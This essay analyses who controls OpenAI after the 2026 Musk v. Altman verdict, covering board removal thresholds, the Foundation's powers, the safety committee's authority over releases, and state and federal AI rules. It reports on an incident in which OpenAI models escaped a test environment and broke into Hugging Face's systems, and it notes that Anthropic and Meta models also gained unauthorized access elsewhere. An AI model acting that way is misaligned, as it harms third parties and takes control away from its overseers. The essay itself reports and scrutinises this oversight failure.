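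Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up." OpenAI has since partly addressed Campbell's complaint by adding Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs its safety committee, to the board. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" under the present members. She thinks they are pressing the company harder for investor returns.

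### What the trial decided

Musk v. Altman opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a commercial business, with Microsoft's help. Control of OpenAI was at stake because he asked the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

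Molo played the Fridman clip on 12 May while challenging OpenAI's position that the nonprofit's board controls the business. Luciano-Adams writes that Altman appeared to acknowledge in the clip that he had de facto control over the board, but this overstates what he said. Altman conceded that the board's power to fire him had failed in practice, but he did not say that he directed its members or kept them from doing their jobs.

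Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged $1,500 an hour, to testify about what the board should have been doing. He said that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He testified that directors oversee the people who manage the nonprofit, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important responsibilities, and that they may properly dismiss a chief executive if they decide he is not advancing the mission.

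Molo then asked Schizer to assume certain facts, including that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe, and that it was just as unacceptable for a chief executive to give directors incomplete or unreliable information. His testimony supports the old board's right to act on its suspicions but doesn't show that they were correct, because he was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove.

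OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk was a competitor with a grudge, who had sought control of OpenAI in 2017 and later founded his own for-profit laboratory, xAI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called the trial "a gigantic irony" for much the same reason. According to Lopatto, Taylor testified that the board had rejected Musk's 2025 takeover bid because one person should not control the mission. This is good reason to doubt Musk's motives and to think that OpenAI would be no freer of one-person control under him. But it has little bearing on the accusations against Altman, because Sutskever wrote his memo and the board published its complaint about candor before Musk sued.

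On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both of Musk's claims were too late under a three-year limit. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, or whether Musk's own conduct should have barred his case.

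Both sides claimed more than the jury found. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Savitt said the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

The jurors also did not rule on the events of November 2023. Altman's dismissal and return were well within the time limit, less than a year before Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, but they were not the breach he was suing over. Musk's lawyers used them as evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission. The verdict form had no question about whether Altman had misled his directors or had become impossible to remove.

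Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would have a hard time, because his deadline to sue was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even if he won on that point, the appeal would only reopen the question of whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity.

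## Who can remove Altman, stop a release or set rules from outside

The jury's verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's directors could fire Altman today and make the decision last. In 2023, Altman told Emily Chang that the board could fire him. OpenAI changed the rules he was relying on in its October 2025 restructuring, which also gave the OpenAI Foundation its Class N shares.

### Removing the chief executive

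OpenAI's new bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group PBC's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, was summarizing an analysis by David Schizer, the governance expert Musk's lawyers had hired, so the public account of the rule is secondhand and comes from one side of a lawsuit. If OpenAI went public in the United States, it would have to file its bylaws, which would show the exact wording.

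Schizer reportedly said that Altman needed only two other directors to keep his job, which doesn't fit the rule as Shopifreaks describes it. In May 2026 the company's board had seven voting members, six of them nonemployees. Removing Altman would have taken two-thirds of those six, or four votes. He had no vote of his own under that rule, so he would have needed three allies. Schizer's figure works if the rule counts all seven directors, because removal would then have taken five votes, and Altman and two others could have prevented it.

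The discrepancy stopped mattering in July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. OpenAI Group PBC now has nine directors, eight of them nonemployees. Removing Altman takes six votes whether or not he can vote himself, so he stays if three other directors support him.

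| Rule | Directors voting | Votes to remove Altman | Allies he needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the nonprofit board, November 2023 | 6, including Altman | 4 | 2 |
| Two-thirds of nonemployee directors, applied to November 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-thirds of nonemployee directors, May 2026 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of nonemployee directors, since July 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Majority of the nonprofit board, if it still applied today | 11, including Altman | 6 | 5 |

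The new rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the only nonemployee directors, and all three voted to dismiss him. Even if the rule had counted the whole board, the four votes out of six would have met the two-thirds threshold exactly. Altman got his job back because of the staff and Microsoft, and a bylaw binds neither. Employees still have this kind of influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a more recent case, drawing on internal Slack messages.

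Four directors removed Altman in a hurry in 2023, which is some reason to require more than a simple majority. But at most companies a simple majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and requiring more weakens the assurance Altman gave Chang. Shopifreaks says that only a little over a third of S&P 500 companies had supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organizations think such rules entrench the people in charge. Those rules usually apply to shareholders' votes, so they are only loosely comparable to a rule for directors.

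### Going through the Foundation

The Foundation's directors can also remove Altman by replacing the directors of OpenAI Group PBC with people willing to dismiss him. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that replacing them takes only a vote of the Foundation's board. That board has 11 members, so six votes would be enough if the decision requires only a simple majority.

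Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Vélez, Vince, the former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. If those two wanted to remove Altman, they would need the support of four of the eight outside directors who serve on both boards, whereas the bylaw requires six of those eight. On paper, the Foundation can therefore get around the two-thirds rule fairly easily.

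It is harder to imagine in practice, because the directors would be voting to remove their colleagues, or themselves, from the company's board. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's power would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's members largely deferred to Altman. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the attorneys general's conditions required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Christiano became the second such director in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

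Not For Private Gain also found that five of the eight outside directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. The paper lists no such ties for Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, so the six votes the bylaw requires would have to include at least three directors with ties. A six-vote majority of the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano also vote, would need only one of them. Business ties give directors a reason to avoid another upheaval, but they don't guarantee loyalty to Altman, since D'Angelo voted to fire him in 2023.

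Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board (three of the present nine) in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Even if they won, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Nobody has tried any of these routes since 2023. The bylaws would state exactly how many votes are needed to dismiss Altman, but without an attempt, nobody can know whether pressure from OpenAI's staff and investors would reverse the decision.

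### Stopping a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

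OpenAI's board had a similar power before the restructuring. Guidelines published soon after the 2023 crisis let the board overrule Altman's decisions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*. OpenAI could have rewritten those guidelines at any time, but it has now promised two attorneys general that the committee will keep this power.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Kolter, at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had delayed one. He said the company had not pushed back. His sworn testimony counts against the view that the committee exists only for show. But a delay is a milder step than a refusal, and the company's acceptance of delays doesn't show what would happen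 if Altman objected. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever overruled a decision he had already made.

Christiano, who is openly worried about the industry, has since joined the committee. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credits him with foundational work on training models from human feedback.

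On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Someone who writes this publicly is unlikely to approve releases just to avoid conflict. But he is only one of several committee members, and two of the others listed by Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo and Nakasone, also serve on the company's board.

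Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she thinks it is very hard to know how well such companies are governed, because "they're not required to make very much public." She also doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the money, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

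The Foundation has its own financial reason to favor speed. Not For Private Gain points to a warrant that will give the Foundation extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and fears that this could bias the committee's decisions on releasing models. The group has also found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. At the trial, Taylor, the Foundation's chair, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. This is accurate about where the safety researchers work, but it is an odd description of a nonprofit that has the power to halt the company's releases.

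AI models can cause harm before a company decides whether to release them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

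The committee has authority over developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have demanded changes if it had known about the earlier escapes. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The old board had also depended on managers to keep it informed. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

Outsiders know even less. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the September 2024 document that defines the committee's powers, and to disclose when and how the committee has used them. If those records showed that the committee had stopped a model Altman wanted to release, they would be strong evidence that he doesn't have the final say.

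### What governments require

In March 2024, Altman's proposed remedy was for governments to make the rules. He had been more specific on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the license. He also wanted independent audits.

In his written testimony for that hearing, Altman also described a safeguard inside OpenAI: AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI at the time, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialize it. The 2025 restructuring ended this arrangement. Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation now has no right to govern AGI beyond its approval of safety decisions and its power over the company's directors. Of everything OpenAI gave up, the nonprofit's right to govern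 AGI may matter most to Altman's claim about who should control it.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system in which companies would need government approval before releasing a model. Altman said it would be "disastrous," though he still supported lighter federal rules. His answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier licensing proposal, because a license that the government can refuse or withdraw is a form of prior approval. His best defense is that he had proposed licensing only for the most capable models.

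OpenAI has also resisted state regulation of AI. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and undergo outside audits, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Altman had called for external audits and safety tests himself, but OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. That August, while California was considering a milder bill, SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

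A single national standard is a reasonable goal, and Altman had asked for a federal agency from the start. But Congress had not passed such a standard, so OpenAI was opposing the only binding rules available at the time.

SB 53 became law anyway and has applied since January 2026. It makes large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. That is a small sum for OpenAI, which is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To comply, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as hacking, and it applies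 mostly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI could therefore break some of its most important safety promises without breaking the framework that SB 53 enforces.

Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). OpenAI also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none is law.

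SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to ask permission before a release, and the accord is voluntary. OpenAI therefore still largely makes the decisions that Altman said no company should be making. Charity law provides the strongest outside check on those decisions. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Bracy reports that California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI.

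### Several laboratories instead of one

Altman's prediction that no one person would control AGI has held up so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build models that are among the most capable or close to them, and none of their chief executives can make decisions for the other companies. Customers who distrust one company can switch to another, and its researchers can also move. In 2023, for example, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's employees.

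Competitors cannot stop one another's releases. Each laboratory depends on its own internal checks, and Anthropic's are no clearer than OpenAI's about who decides on a release. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told him he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

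Rivalry also pushes companies to move faster. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the contest between the two companies. OpenAI anticipated this danger in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group PBC adopt the charter, but the promise isn't in its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain considers it not legally binding. Keeping the promise would leave fewer companies competing to build AGI, so OpenAI evidently thought when it wrote the charter that a race could be worse than a single careful leader.

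Having several AI laboratories has not ensured that at least one is safe. Models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, although Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious.

The present balance may not last. Christiano writes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while his own estimate is several months to several years. Improvements in AI would then directly produce more and better AI researchers, and the first laboratory to automate its research might widen its lead over the others.

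Automation would also change the balance of power inside OpenAI. The staff's threat to resign could bring Altman back in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did most of the research, that threat would be much less effective, whether the staff wanted to rescue a chief executive from his board or restrain him. Control would depend more on who had the legal right to direct those systems, and the number of votes needed to remove Altman would matter much more than it did in 2023.
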